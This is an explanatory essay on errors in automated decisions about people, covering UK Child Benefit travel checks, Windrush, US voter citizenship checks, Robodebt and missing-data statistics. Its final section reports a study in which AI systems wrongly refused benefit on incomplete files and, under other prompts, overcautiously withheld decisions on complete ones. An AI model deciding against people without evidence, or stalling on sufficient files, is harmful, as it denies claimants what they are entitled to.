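# Missing evidence and personal circumstances in automated decisions: pausing, requesting data, overriding and reopening

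## Decisions made from records, and where a reviewer can step in

An automated decision about a person is one that a computer system makes, or largely settles, from stored data. Benefit agencies use such systems to find claims that may have lapsed, tax authorities to pick returns for checking, immigration authorities to sort applications, lenders to score borrowers, and health insurers to approve or refuse treatment. The stored data about a person that the system reads to classify their case is called the *record*. Records can be out of date, omit the fact that matters, or contain contradictory entries. The classification can then be wrong even though the software did what its designers intended.

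An *operative fact* is a fact on which the outcome depends under the governing rule, such as where a claimant lives or how much a borrower earns. An *insufficient file* is one in which at least one operative fact is missing, unsupported or contradicted. A *reviewer* is a person with authority to change the outcome of a case, before or after the decision. An employee who can only read the file and comment on it is not a reviewer.

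### One claim, from record to consequence

Child Benefit is a weekly payment from the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), to about 6.9 million families. In 2026-27 it is £27.05 a week for a first child. Claimants must be responsible for a child and, with some exceptions, must be present and ordinarily resident in the UK. Under *The Child Benefit (General) Regulations 2006*, a resident who goes abroad temporarily still counts as present for the first eight weeks, or for twelve if the absence is connected with medical treatment or a death in the family. *CBTM10030*, a page of HMRC's staff manual, adds that the absence must be unlikely, when it begins, to last more than 52 weeks.

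HMRC seldom hears from claimants about any of this. It can accept a claim for a newborn and have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16. In 2024 it began a pilot that compared claims with travel data from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes the process in enough detail to follow a case through it. The example here uses an invented claimant, Anna, who is self-employed and has one daughter.

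HMRC sent the Home Office the names, National Insurance numbers, birth dates and addresses of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office compared them with passenger details that airlines submit before travel. Anna's details match a flight out of the UK, with no flight back for twelve weeks.

The next step is to apply a threshold. The Home Office returned every claimant with an apparent absence of twelve weeks or longer, so Anna, at exactly twelve, is on the list. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) calls a cut-off like this a mechanical rule, meaning a fixed step-by-step procedure for turning data into a decision. Some mechanical rules are also actuarial, meaning they are based on how often something happened in past cases. Credit scoring usually works this way, with an extra step in which a model produces a score and the lender chooses the score below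 which it refuses.

Crossing the threshold flagged a claimant as someone who might no longer live in the UK, but it did not show that they had lost their entitlement. The Home Office had advised HMRC that travel data alone could not determine residence. Experienced staff therefore checked the payroll tax system for signs of continuing UK employment, and dropped 12% of the matches because they found such signs. Payroll data do not cover the self-employed, so this check does not remove Anna's match.

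The process first affects her when HMRC opens an enquiry, stops her payments at once and writes to ask for evidence that she lives in the UK. HMRC then decides whether to continue the benefit, and ends it if she does not reply. Afterwards she can appeal or ask HMRC to look at the decision again, which it calls a mandatory reconsideration.

Much of a reviewer's opportunity to step in comes after a system classifies a person and before that classification affects them. HMRC widened the check in August 2025. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that by late July 2026 it had closed about 23,700 of the resulting cases and confirmed about 14,400 of those claimants as eligible. HMRC had dropped the upfront payroll check for that rollout, and better screening would have put fewer eligible people on the list. The table shows what a reviewer can do and when.

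| Action | When | What it involves | In Anna's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the file | Before the decision | Checking that each operative fact is present, supported and uncontradicted | Noticing that the file contains no reason for the absence |
| Routing out | Before | Moving the case from automatic processing to a human official | Passing her match to an official because payroll data cannot clear her |
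| Hold | Before | Stopping any step against the person while evidence comes in, with their present position kept | Continuing to pay her during the enquiry |
| Evidence request | Before | Putting a question to the person, another body or another database to fill a named gap | Asking when she came home, or why she was away |
| Contextual override | Before or after | Departing from the system's result because of a circumstance the system did not take into account | Paying her despite an absence beyond the limit, if the law allows it |
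| Reopening | After | Deciding a closed case again because of new evidence or an error in the old record | Restoring the benefit when a ferry ticket turns up |

### Hold and suspension

People call both a hold and a suspension "pausing" a case, but they affect the person in nearly opposite ways. Under a hold, the organisation takes no adverse action until somebody has looked at the evidence. A suspension stops a payment or service before anyone has decided the case, so the person goes without it during the enquiry.

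In the pilot and the 2025 rollout, HMRC suspended payments when it opened an enquiry. When it restarted the check in March 2026, it held off suspending payments for a month to give claimants time to prove they were eligible. If Anna needs three weeks to get a letter from a foreign hospital, she goes without Child Benefit for that time under the earlier process but keeps receiving it under the later one.

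HMRC defended immediate suspension by telling the National Audit Office that benefit law gives it discretion to act where eligibility appears to be in question. The pilot seemed to support the policy, since HMRC judged 61% of the 3,656 claimants it investigated to be ineligible. But HMRC also stopped payments to the other roughly 1,400 people, whom it did not find ineligible. The 61% may also slightly overstate the check's accuracy, because HMRC ended payments to people who never replied, and some of them may have been eligible.

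A hold protects only what the person already has. If HMRC had put one on Anna's original claim, in the weeks after her daughter's birth, she would have had no money while she waited, much as if HMRC had refused her.

### Taking part in a decision, and reviewing it afterwards

Organisations tend to use "human review" for checks made both before and after payments stop. The staff who checked payroll records before HMRC opened an enquiry helped decide whose payments would stop, while an official who handles a mandatory reconsideration reviews the case after they have stopped.

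In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts human involvement as meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision, while the person involved can still change it. That person must also have the authority and training to do so, and must consider the relevant data. Occasional spot-checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions with no human involvement. For example, the ICO classes a bank's credit limit decisions as solely automated when a system sets the limits from customer profiles and a human looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome. It does not class an employer's decision as solely automated when a clocking-in system flags lateness and a manager reviews the data before deciding whether to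 issue a warning.

When a reviewer must intervene depends on which step is the decision. Another draft page, the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The predicted risk level is a profile, and the decision is the use of that profile to triage patients. To intervene in time, a nurse has to check the risk level before it fixes the order of treatment, because investigating a complaint the next day is too late to affect the decision.

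The distinction matters in law. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), written by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, explains that under data protection law human review both helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is a compliance task in its own right. For someone designing a process, the main practical difference is that a reviewer who looks at cases before the decision can see all of them, while the bank's reviewer sees only the cases of customers who complained.

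### Wrong facts, missing facts, and circumstances with no field

Anna's file shows a flight out and no return flight for twelve weeks. If nobody adds anything to the file, the regulations cover her for eight of those weeks but not the other four, which are worth £108.20. In this example, she remained ordinarily resident throughout and had planned a short trip. What a reviewer has to do next depends on what actually happened.

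Perhaps Anna came home by ferry after five weeks. The pilot scheme used only airline data, so it did not record the crossing. The length of absence in the record is then wrong, and the reviewer *corrects* it. Anna keeps her benefit because five weeks is under the eight-week limit.

Perhaps she really was away for twelve weeks because her daughter was having hospital treatment abroad. Every entry in the file is then true, but under the regulations the longer limit depends on the reason for the absence, which travel data don't record. Once the reviewer supplies that reason, as they must, the limit is twelve weeks and she is within it.

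Perhaps Anna instead went to see friends for six weeks, and cancelled flights kept her there for another six. The dates are right, HMRC knows the reason, and the file contains everything the regulations refer to. The regulations allow for illness and death but not for being stranded, so a reviewer who applies them again gets the same answer as before, eight weeks. Anna can get a different result only if somebody departs from that answer, which is a *contextual override*.

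A simple test is to improve the file and apply the same rule again. If the result changes in Anna's favour, she was entitled all along and needs no exception. If it does not, she can only ask for an exception, and the reviewer needs the power to grant one.

Sometimes nobody has that power. The claimant in *GL -v- HMRC* (2023), an Upper Tribunal case, received tax credits, a different payment with the same eight-week limit. She went to Spain in July 2020 for what she expected to be a short work trip, but was away for just over eleven weeks because, by her account, she had to self-isolate and flights were cancelled during the Covid-19 pandemic. HMRC ended her award from 28 August. Nobody disputed the dates, and the first tribunal broadly accepted her explanation, but the Upper Tribunal judge held that tribunals cannot extend the eight weeks, however good the reason for the delay. HMRC had argued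 that its general powers to manage payments let it waive the limit in exceptional cases. The judge had "serious doubts" about this but did not have to rule on it.

Part of the award was Child Tax Credit. On appeal, HMRC conceded that EU social security law, which still applied at the time, prevented it from ending that part because of an absence in another EU country. The claimant had therefore never needed an exception for Child Tax Credit. An existing rule and the undisputed fact that she was in Spain settled the point, but nobody had raised it before the first tribunal decided the case. She gained little from the concession, since her son left full-time education a few days after the award ended, but it is a good reason to check all the ordinary rules before asking for leniency.

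Lawmakers can also move a circumstance from one category to another. If they had added a pandemic ground to the eight-week rule, being stranded would have become an ordinary operative fact, and an airline's cancellation notice would have been enough to establish it.

Statistical models have the same divide, with input fields in place of legal conditions. A lender can correct a wrong income or fill in a missing one. But a model has the same fixed set of inputs for everybody, as Iakovlev and Liang (2024) point out in *The Value of Context*. A job applicant whose old arrest came from environmental activism could explain this to a human interviewer, but a model can use that context only if its designers made a field for it. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, call this partial observability and list it among the causes of exceptions. It occurs when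 two kinds of people look alike in the data and the model treats both in the way that suits one of them. Their example is a computer science department that admits graduate students on undergraduate subject and grades alone, and so misses good applicants who studied something else and then worked in the field. Cen and Raghavan separate being an exception from the existing right to have wrong data corrected because these applicants' grades are already correct.

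### Meehl's broken leg

The standard example of such an exception comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared trained professionals' judgement with predictions from statistical formulas. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An observer who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero.

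The example has lasted because seeing a plaster cast takes no professional insight and anyone can check the claim. Broken legs are rare, so recording more of Glotz's Fridays would probably not have improved the table, yet this one fact outweighs everything in it about his habits. The table will be a good guide again once the leg has healed. Forecasting researchers now use "broken-leg cue" as a technical term. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) applies it to information that a forecaster may have and a statistical model may lack, such as a supply shortage or a planned promotion.

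Meehl's main conclusion was that statistical prediction does at least as well as professional judgement when the possible outcomes are few and both have the same data. He did not intend the broken-leg example as a general licence to overrule formulas. He accepted that people notice unusual things, but insisted on scoring their exceptions as one would score the formula, by counting how often they turn out right. A reviewer who makes too many exceptions can easily do worse than the formula.

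Iakovlev and Liang give a similar warning based on theory. They compare an algorithm that has many fixed inputs with a human who sees fewer facts, but facts chosen to suit the individual. If nobody knows in advance which unusual facts matter, the expected benefit of choosing them shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows, and a person who gains from an accurate assessment should prefer the algorithm. Under mild conditions, fourteen facts are enough to make the algorithm preferable when it sees 90% of them and the human sees 10%. This result can fail when people know beforehand what a particular fact implies, for example that a broken leg will probably keep someone from going to the cinema. That suggests a fairly demanding standard for reviewers, who should be able to explain why a circumstance changes the prediction, not just that it is unusual.

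The example also fits predictions better than it fits legal rules. By Friday evening we will know whether the table's prediction about Glotz or the observer's was correct. The flag on Anna's claim can also be proved wrong, because twelve weeks without a return flight only suggests that she may have moved abroad, and proof that she spent most of that time at home would disprove that. The eight-week limit is a rule and makes no prediction, so the cancelled flights of the claimant in *GL* could not prove it wrong. She had been away for longer than eight weeks, and the question was whether anyone had the authority to take her reason into account.

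## How incomplete, outdated and contradictory records mislead

The invented case of Anna began with records that showed a flight out of Britain but no flight back. The data would show the same gap whether a mother had moved abroad or come home by ferry. Gaps like this are one of five common ways a record can mislead, and no single fix works for all five. An official can find some errors by checking a second database, but others concern facts that no database contains.

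### A blank read as a fact

A blank in a record may mean that something did not happen, that nobody recorded it, or that the entry is in another agency's files. How strongly a blank suggests that an event did not happen depends on how reliably the record would have shown it. If the British checks had covered every ferry, train and plane, the lack of a record of Anna's return would have been strong evidence that she was still away. They covered only flights, so the evidence was much weaker.

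The best-known British example is the Windrush scandal, named after a ship that brought Caribbean migrants to Britain in 1948. The Immigration Act 1971 let Commonwealth citizens who had already settled in the country stay permanently, but the Home Office gave many of them no document to prove it and kept no complete list of them. For decades this made little difference. Then the government required employers, landlords and public services to check people's immigration status, and lawful residents without papers looked the same as people with no right to be there. Wendy Williams's *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (2020), an independent review for the government, describes people who lost jobs, homes and medical care. The Home Office detained some of them and removed others from the country. Missing papers were very poor evidence that someone was in Britain unlawfully, because the Home Office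 had never issued papers to many lawful residents.

### Facts that were true once

A correct entry can become wrong if nobody updates it. Many immigrants to the United States get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs the federal pension system, records them as non-citizens at that point. The SSA does not consistently update the entry when they naturalise, according to the League of Women Voters, a civic group that is suing over the use of these data.

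The Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General, in *Accuracy of the Social Security Administration’s Numident File* (2006), took a random sample of 810 people listed as non-citizens and found that 57 of them, or 7%, had since become citizens, which implied about 3.3 million outdated entries. The inspectors considered this estimate conservative because immigration officials could supply citizenship data for only 506 of the 810. If the rest were similar, the true share was about 11%. The inspectors still called the file as a whole "generally accurate", which was fair because most of its 435 million records belonged to people born in the US as citizens. Almost all the outdated entries belonged to people who had become citizens after being listed as non-citizens.

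These entries began to matter for elections in 2025. Other agencies had mostly used the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. After an executive order from President Trump, DHS connected SAVE to the SSA's records and let states check their whole voter rolls at once. According to an investigation by The Texas Tribune (2026) and the newsroom ProPublica, SAVE first checked the SSA's citizenship entry. If that showed a non-citizen, DHS searched other databases for more recent information, but it could reach some of its own most accurate records only with a DHS identification number, which it could not always find. DHS could therefore flag a voter as a possible non-citizen while holding proof of that voter's naturalisation.

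Texas ran more than 18 million registered voters through SAVE and announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential non-citizens. The Texas Tribune reported in the summer of 2026 that counties wrote to people on the list asking for proof of citizenship, and cancelled the registrations of those who did not reply within 30 days. Officials treated silence as confirmation of the old entry, which added a second error to the first. The state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, already had proof of citizenship on file for some of these voters. The state did not ask the department to check the list until May 2026, and told counties that summer to reinstate the citizens the department had identified.

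The number of known mistakes grew as officials checked more closely. In February 2026 the Tribune and ProPublica counted at least 87 citizens on the list. *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (Contreras, 2026) reports that by September the state had confirmed 578, or 21% of everyone flagged. In a press release quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026), the state attributes 506 of those confirmations to passport data that DHS added to SAVE after Texas had run its search. With that data, Texas would probably never have flagged those 506 people.

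Even 21% is best read as a minimum. Texas referred another 117 cases to its attorney general as potential non-citizen voting. That leaves about 2,000 people it has neither confirmed as citizens nor referred. Some may be non-citizens who registered but never voted, and some may be citizens who did not answer a letter. In Denton County, near Dallas, staff had settled only 26 of 84 cases by February. Twelve of those voters had proved they were citizens. The other fourteen had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway.

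Other places found higher error rates. After DHS added passport data, the list for St. Louis County, Missouri, fell from 691 people to 133, and Boone County's fell from 74 to 33. In Maricopa County, Arizona, prosecutors examined 60 flagged people who had voted and found that 52 were citizens, according to Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026). These rates aren't really comparable with the Texan one, because Missouri had searched only about 6,000 voters it already had reason to suspect, likely including many naturalised citizens, and the Arizona prosecutors looked only at people who had voted. But none of the results supports treating a SAVE flag as proof that someone isn't a citizen.

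Flagged voters can have their registration cancelled, and DHS also considers them for criminal investigation. By early 2026 it had processed over 59 million voter queries and referred about 10,000 people for further inquiry, according to PolitiFact. In June the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), set the expanded system aside for breaching privacy and administrative law, and criticised the agencies for relying on citizenship data they knew to be unreliable. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reported that in September the Court allowed states to use the system again, though they could check only individual voters until after the November elections.

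Texas had made much the same mistake in 2019, when it announced that 95,000 registered voters might be non-citizens. Many turned out to be naturalised citizens whose data were out of date (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Reinstating such a voter fixes one registration, but the next agency to consult the old record will find the same error unless someone also corrects the record at its source.

### The right total for the wrong period

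Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government claimed money back from benefit recipients by comparing the income they had reported with tax office data. Their benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had totals for longer periods, often a whole year, so the system spread each total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose Ben earned A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefit for the remaining 13, earning nothing. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$150 in that fortnight. These figures are invented.

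| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit that Ben received | None, as he made no claim | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None, as he made no claim | A$175 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Averaging adds A$1,000 of earnings to each fortnight when Ben earned nothing. That is A$850 above the threshold, so his benefit for the fortnight appears to drop by A$425, to A$175. Over 13 fortnights he seems to owe A$5,525, although he reported his income honestly and was paid the correct amount.

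These errors do not cancel out over the year. Averaging also understates what he earned while working, but he received no benefit in those fortnights, so there is nothing to set against the supposed debt. Even if he had stayed on the benefit all year, correctly receiving nothing while he worked, the averaged figures would entitle him to 26 payments of A$175, or A$4,550. He would have received A$7,800, so he would still appear to owe A$3,250. Averaging is safe when someone earns about the same every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

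The tax record correctly showed that Ben earned A$26,000, but the decision depended on his income in each fortnight, which the file did not contain. An annual total can give an official a reason to ask for payslips, but it can't establish a debt without them. Robodebt required recipients to explain the discrepancy, sometimes years later, and used their average income when they did not supply fortnightly figures.

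In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government accepted that it had no proper basis for a debt calculated this way. In 2021, the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* and recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

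### Records that conflict or belong to someone else

A system has to match a record to the right person before using it. In the United States, private companies compile criminal-record checks for employers and landlords, largely from court files. Many of those files contain no Social Security number, so the companies match people by name, date of birth and sometimes address. This can easily fail when names are common. If 20,000 adults share a first and last name and their birth dates are spread over fifty years, or about 18,000 days, an average of slightly more than one of them was born on each day. Even an exact match on name and date of birth will then often find the wrong person.

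In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered two large background-check companies to pay US$10.5 million to people they had harmed, plus a US$2.5 million penalty. Among other failings, the companies had not done enough to tell applicants with common names apart, for instance by requiring middle names.

Lageson and Stewart (2024), in *The Problem with Criminal Records*, compared official state reports on 101 people with two private background checks, one from a federally regulated service and one from an unregulated service. On the regulated checks, 60% of participants had at least one false positive, meaning an entry that the state report did not support, and 90% had at least one false negative, meaning an omission of something in the state report. On the unregulated checks, the figures were 50% and 92%. Some entries also lacked the outcome of a case, so a reader could not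 tell whether a charge had led to a conviction. The sample is small, and people with long histories have more entries to get wrong, so the rates for ordinary job applicants are probably lower. State reports also contain mistakes. Still, the omissions make it hard to defend these checks as over-cautious, since they miss some people's convictions as well as reporting false entries about others.

Two records about the right person can also conflict. When officials in Travis County, Texas, compared their SAVE list with driving-licence files, they found that 11 of 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship. But in an April letter reported by The Texas Tribune (2026), the state's chief election official warned that the licence files are also sometimes wrong about a person's current citizenship. For example, someone may have renewed a licence as a permanent resident and naturalised the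 next month.

Always trusting one database over another would therefore produce its own errors. It is usually more useful to ask what document each entry is based on and when somebody last checked it. In Boone County, the second man on the list had a registration form initialled by an election worker who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. That form explained the conflict better than another database search could have. Agreement between databases needs the same scrutiny, because two matching entries count as a single piece of evidence if one was copied from the other.

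### Circumstances nobody recorded

A file can be accurate, current and about the right person and still have no place for the fact that matters. Caring duties are a common example. In the late 2010s, Austria's public employment service developed a model to predict job seekers' chances of finding work, and planned to use it to decide how much support to offer them. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) points out that the model counted caring duties only for women. A father who looked after a disabled child all day got the same prediction as an otherwise identical man with no caring duties.

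Checking his entries against other databases would not have exposed the problem, because none of them was wrong. Someone had to know about the child and know that the model could not use that information for a man. Records can omit illness in the same way. An appointment system may correctly record that a claimant failed to attend but have no field for the fact that she was in hospital. If the rule excuses people who have a good reason, the file lacks a fact the decision depends on, even though the form is complete.

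Adding a field helps only if people fill it in, and those with the most to report may be least able to.

### Three types of missing data

The statistician Donald Rubin set out the standard approach to missing data in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). He asked what determines whether a value is missing, and the usual classification that grew out of his work has three types. An invented survey shows how they differ. A benefit office asks 1,000 claimants whether they care for a relative for at least 35 hours a week. Of these, 200 do, but only 700 claimants return the form.

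Data are *missing completely at random* if the chance that a value is missing has nothing to do with the person. Suppose everyone replied and a courier then lost 300 forms at random. About 20% of the remaining 700 will come from carers, so the office can estimate the number of carers quite well from them.

Data are *missing at random*, a rather misleading name, if the chance that they are missing depends only on things the office has recorded. For example, older claimants may reply less often because they struggle with the online form, and they may also be more likely to be carers. If carers and non-carers of the same age are equally likely to reply, the raw replies understate the proportion of carers only because older claimants are underrepresented. The office knows everyone's age, so it can estimate the proportion in each age group and use those estimates to correct the overall figure.

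Data are *missing not at random* if, even among people who look alike in the record, the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Suppose full-time carers have little time for forms, so only 60 of 200 reply, compared with 640 of 800 non-carers. Carers then make up less than 9% of the 700 people who replied, but 47% (140) of the 300 who did not.

Many systems fill a blank with a default value. If this office's software enters "no caring duties", it will be wrong about 140 of the 300. A more sophisticated method, *imputation*, estimates missing values from the values that are present. Using the rate seen in the replies, it would give an estimate of about 26 carers among the 300, when there are 140. Better software would not solve this, because the 700 forms would look the same if caring were rare. The office needs information from outside those forms, and could get some by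 telephoning a random sample of the people who did not reply.

Imputation has another limit for all three types. It can give a good estimate of how many claimants are carers without showing whether a particular claimant is one. The estimate may be enough for a budget forecast, but not for a decision about that claimant's benefit.

The earlier cases fit this scheme fairly well. Robodebt's averaging was a form of imputation, and it failed worst for people whose earnings varied most. The SSA's records can miss a change from non-citizen to citizen, which can affect only people who have naturalised. In both cases the errors fell on people whose circumstances had changed.

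### How a 97% success rate produces mostly wrong flags

Errors that are rare across a whole population can still make up most of the cases a system flags. In an invented example, a benefit has 10,000 claimants, of whom 300 have moved abroad and lost their entitlement. A travel check flags everyone who seems to have left and not come back, and it catches 270 of them. Another 3,000 claimants still live in the country but have taken a trip, and the data are missing the return journey for 300 of these travellers. The check flags them too, so 300 of its 570 flags are wrong.

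| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved abroad | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Resident, took a trip | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |
| Resident, did not travel | 0 | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| Total | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

The check flags 90% of the people who have moved and correctly does not flag 9,400 of the 9,700 residents (97%). But only 270 of the 570 flags (47%) are correct, so an agency that stopped payment to everyone flagged would be wrong more than half the time.

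The reason is that residents far outnumber people who have moved, so a small error rate among residents produces as many flags as a high success rate among the others. If *p* is the share of claimants who have moved, *s* the share of those whom the check catches, and *f* the share of residents whom it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is 0.03, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is about 0.031, which gives 0.47. If only 1% of claimants had moved and *s* and *f* stayed the same, the share would fall to about 23%. An agency therefore can't assume a check that did well on a suspicious group will do equally well on everybody.

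The flags are still useful for deciding whom to ask first, because a flagged claimant has a 47% chance of having moved, compared with 3% for a claimant picked at random. For nine in ten flags to be right, there could be only 30 wrong flags alongside the same 270 correct ones. The travel data would have to miss only 1% of residents' return journeys, instead of the current 10%. Running the same search again would not help, because it would find the same gaps.

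The 97% figure also doesn't show that the check wrongly flags 10% of the residents who travelled and none of those who stayed at home. If people with family abroad travel more than others, they will face more mistaken enquiries, even though the system has no information about their families.

The Texan figures follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. The 578 confirmed citizens on the state's list were about 0.003% of its registered voters, but at least a fifth of the people it flagged. The Washington Times (2026) reported that DHS had lowered SAVE's accuracy target from 99% to 97%, and that measured accuracy had fallen from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. Accuracy here means how often staff verified a record correctly in manual reviews. A county clerk with a list of flagged voters needs to know what share of people on such lists turn out to be non-citizens, and can't work that out from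 the 98%.

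## Judging whether the file is sufficient to decide

Before acting on a flag, a reviewer has to judge whether the file is sufficient, which takes four steps:

1. List the operative facts, working from the governing rule and any official guidance on it.
2. Match each operative fact to evidence in the file.
3. Mark the facts that have no evidence, and those on which the evidence conflicts.
4. Work out whether the answers to these open points could change the outcome. If they could, get more evidence. If they could not, decide.

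The list in step 1 has to come from the rule, because claimants often don't know which of their circumstances matter. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on how well AI serves people without lawyers, points out that people who don't know which facts are relevant may leave them out. A reviewer who works only from the claimant's letter will tend to miss the same facts.

### A worked example: quitting over a pay cut

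*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Colorado unemployment insurance case. The benefit supports people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own, and people who quit can sometimes qualify. An employer cut a worker's pay from US$35 to US$25 an hour, citing budget constraints, and said the cut was permanent. The worker quit within a week of the cut taking effect. Similar jobs in the area paid US$32 to US$38 an hour.

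The rule requires that the cut was unreasonable, and that the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms. State guidance lists what an official should consider when judging whether a cut was unreasonable.

| Point to establish | Evidence in the file | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conditions | Local pay for the job | Partly supported |
| The employer's finances | The employer's mention of budget constraints | Stated, without detail |
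| Whether the cut applied to everyone in the same kind of job | None | Gap |
| Whether colleagues accepted it | None | Gap |
| Whether the worker objected | None, apart from the resignation | Gap |
| Whether the worker accepted the new terms | Resignation within a week | Supported |

Afane and colleagues give no verdict on this case, but the test suggests one. The cut was 29% and left the worker US$7 below the bottom of the local range, so an official might well find it unreasonable without asking about the worker's colleagues. Whether the worker objected is harder to judge. Some officials might treat a prompt resignation as an objection, but the rule seems to require both an objection and a refusal of the new terms, and the file doesn't show whether the worker complained before leaving. An official who reads the rule that way can't yet decide and should ask the worker.

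Suppose the worker had written on the claim form, "I never complained about it." On the same reading, the claim fails the second requirement. Unless the worker had another good reason for quitting, the official can refuse the claim without finding out how the employer treated colleagues, because the missing information would not change the result.

### The formal version

Afane and colleagues write the test in set notation. *R* is the set of requirements in the rule, *F* is the set of facts in the case, and the information gap *G* is the set of requirements that the facts do not support:

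*G* = {*r* ∈ *R* : *r* is not satisfied by *F*}

A system should decide only if *G* is empty. Otherwise it should answer "inconclusive" and list what is missing.

Read literally, this is too strict, because it treats a requirement that the facts disprove as a gap in the evidence. If the worker never complained, no evidence could fill that gap, and the official could never refuse the claim. The researchers' software avoids this problem by stopping only for critical gaps, such as those that could determine the outcome.

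*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a set of puzzles with missing information, uses a definition that fits step 4 better. A problem is underspecified if the known facts and rules do not settle the answer. In some of the planning puzzles, part of the starting position is unknown but the best solution is the same whatever that part is, so the correct response is "No questions needed". By this definition, the file for a benefit claim is sufficient if every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same decision.

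Possible answers to the missing facts have to be tested in combination. Suppose nobody knows whether the pay cut was unreasonable or whether the worker objected, and payment requires a yes to both. A reviewer who assumes both answers are no, then changes one at a time, will get a refusal each time and could wrongly conclude that neither gap matters.

Which possibilities count as plausible depends on policy as well as logic, because no file can rule out every remote one. In some of their tests, for example, Afane and colleagues told the systems to assume that claimants were able to work and had earned enough to qualify unless the file indicated otherwise. An organisation should write such assumptions down, because its reviewers will not check them.

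### Testing AI systems on files with facts removed

The pay-cut case comes from a study of whether AI systems notice that a file is insufficient. Researchers from Stanford University worked with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which gave them the materials it uses to train adjudicators, the officials who decide claims. From these they wrote 250 questions, mostly about whether someone was entitled to benefits. They left 111 questions complete and withheld one to four critical facts from the other 139 (56%), so that the correct answer to those was "inconclusive".

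They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about documents. Every system received the relevant Colorado law and guidance with each question. The table shows how often each set-up gave the correct answer.

| Set-up | All questions | Complete files | Insufficient files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 42% | 84% | 8% |
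| Gemini 3, standard prompt | 48% | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 54% | 85% | 30% |
| NotebookLM, standard prompt | 44% | 90% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 64% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, detailed instructions | 75% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2, detailed instructions | 80% | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC, the researchers' checklist method | 89% | 89% | 89% |

With the standard prompt, the four systems recognised an average of 15% of insufficient files. That prompt asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention that the systems could answer "inconclusive", which probably made the result worse, but an agency could easily write a similar prompt. The systems did worst when a file was nearly complete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM recognised only 7% of files with one fact missing as insufficient, whereas GPT 5.2 recognised 70% of those with four facts missing.

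The errors could also be heavily skewed towards one outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benefit in 94 of the 139 insufficient cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. It treated missing support for a claim as evidence against it, much as British officials treated missing papers in the Windrush cases.

The detailed instructions told each system to withhold a decision when critical information was missing and to say what it needed. All three systems tested this way improved on insufficient files, but GPT 5.2 became too cautious, and its accuracy on complete files fell from 85% to 68%. The effect was stronger when the researchers added gap-finding instructions to five established prompting techniques, such as having a model reason step by step. These combinations recognised 84% to 96% of the insufficient files but got only 50% to 74% of the complete ones right.

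SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists) checks in stages whether the file is sufficient to decide. Software first retrieves the relevant law and guidance, and one AI agent turns them into a checklist without assessing the case. A second agent compares the checklist with the facts and marks each item as satisfied or unaddressed, quoting the supporting passage for each satisfied item. A third reviews the satisfied and unaddressed items and can overturn the second agent's findings. The system decides only if no critical gap remains, and otherwise lists the evidence it needs.

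SPEC ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that recognised only 8% of insufficient files with the standard prompt, so the improvement came from the procedure. Merging the second and third agents lowered accuracy on insufficient files from 89% to 70%, and using one agent for every stage lowered it to 75%.

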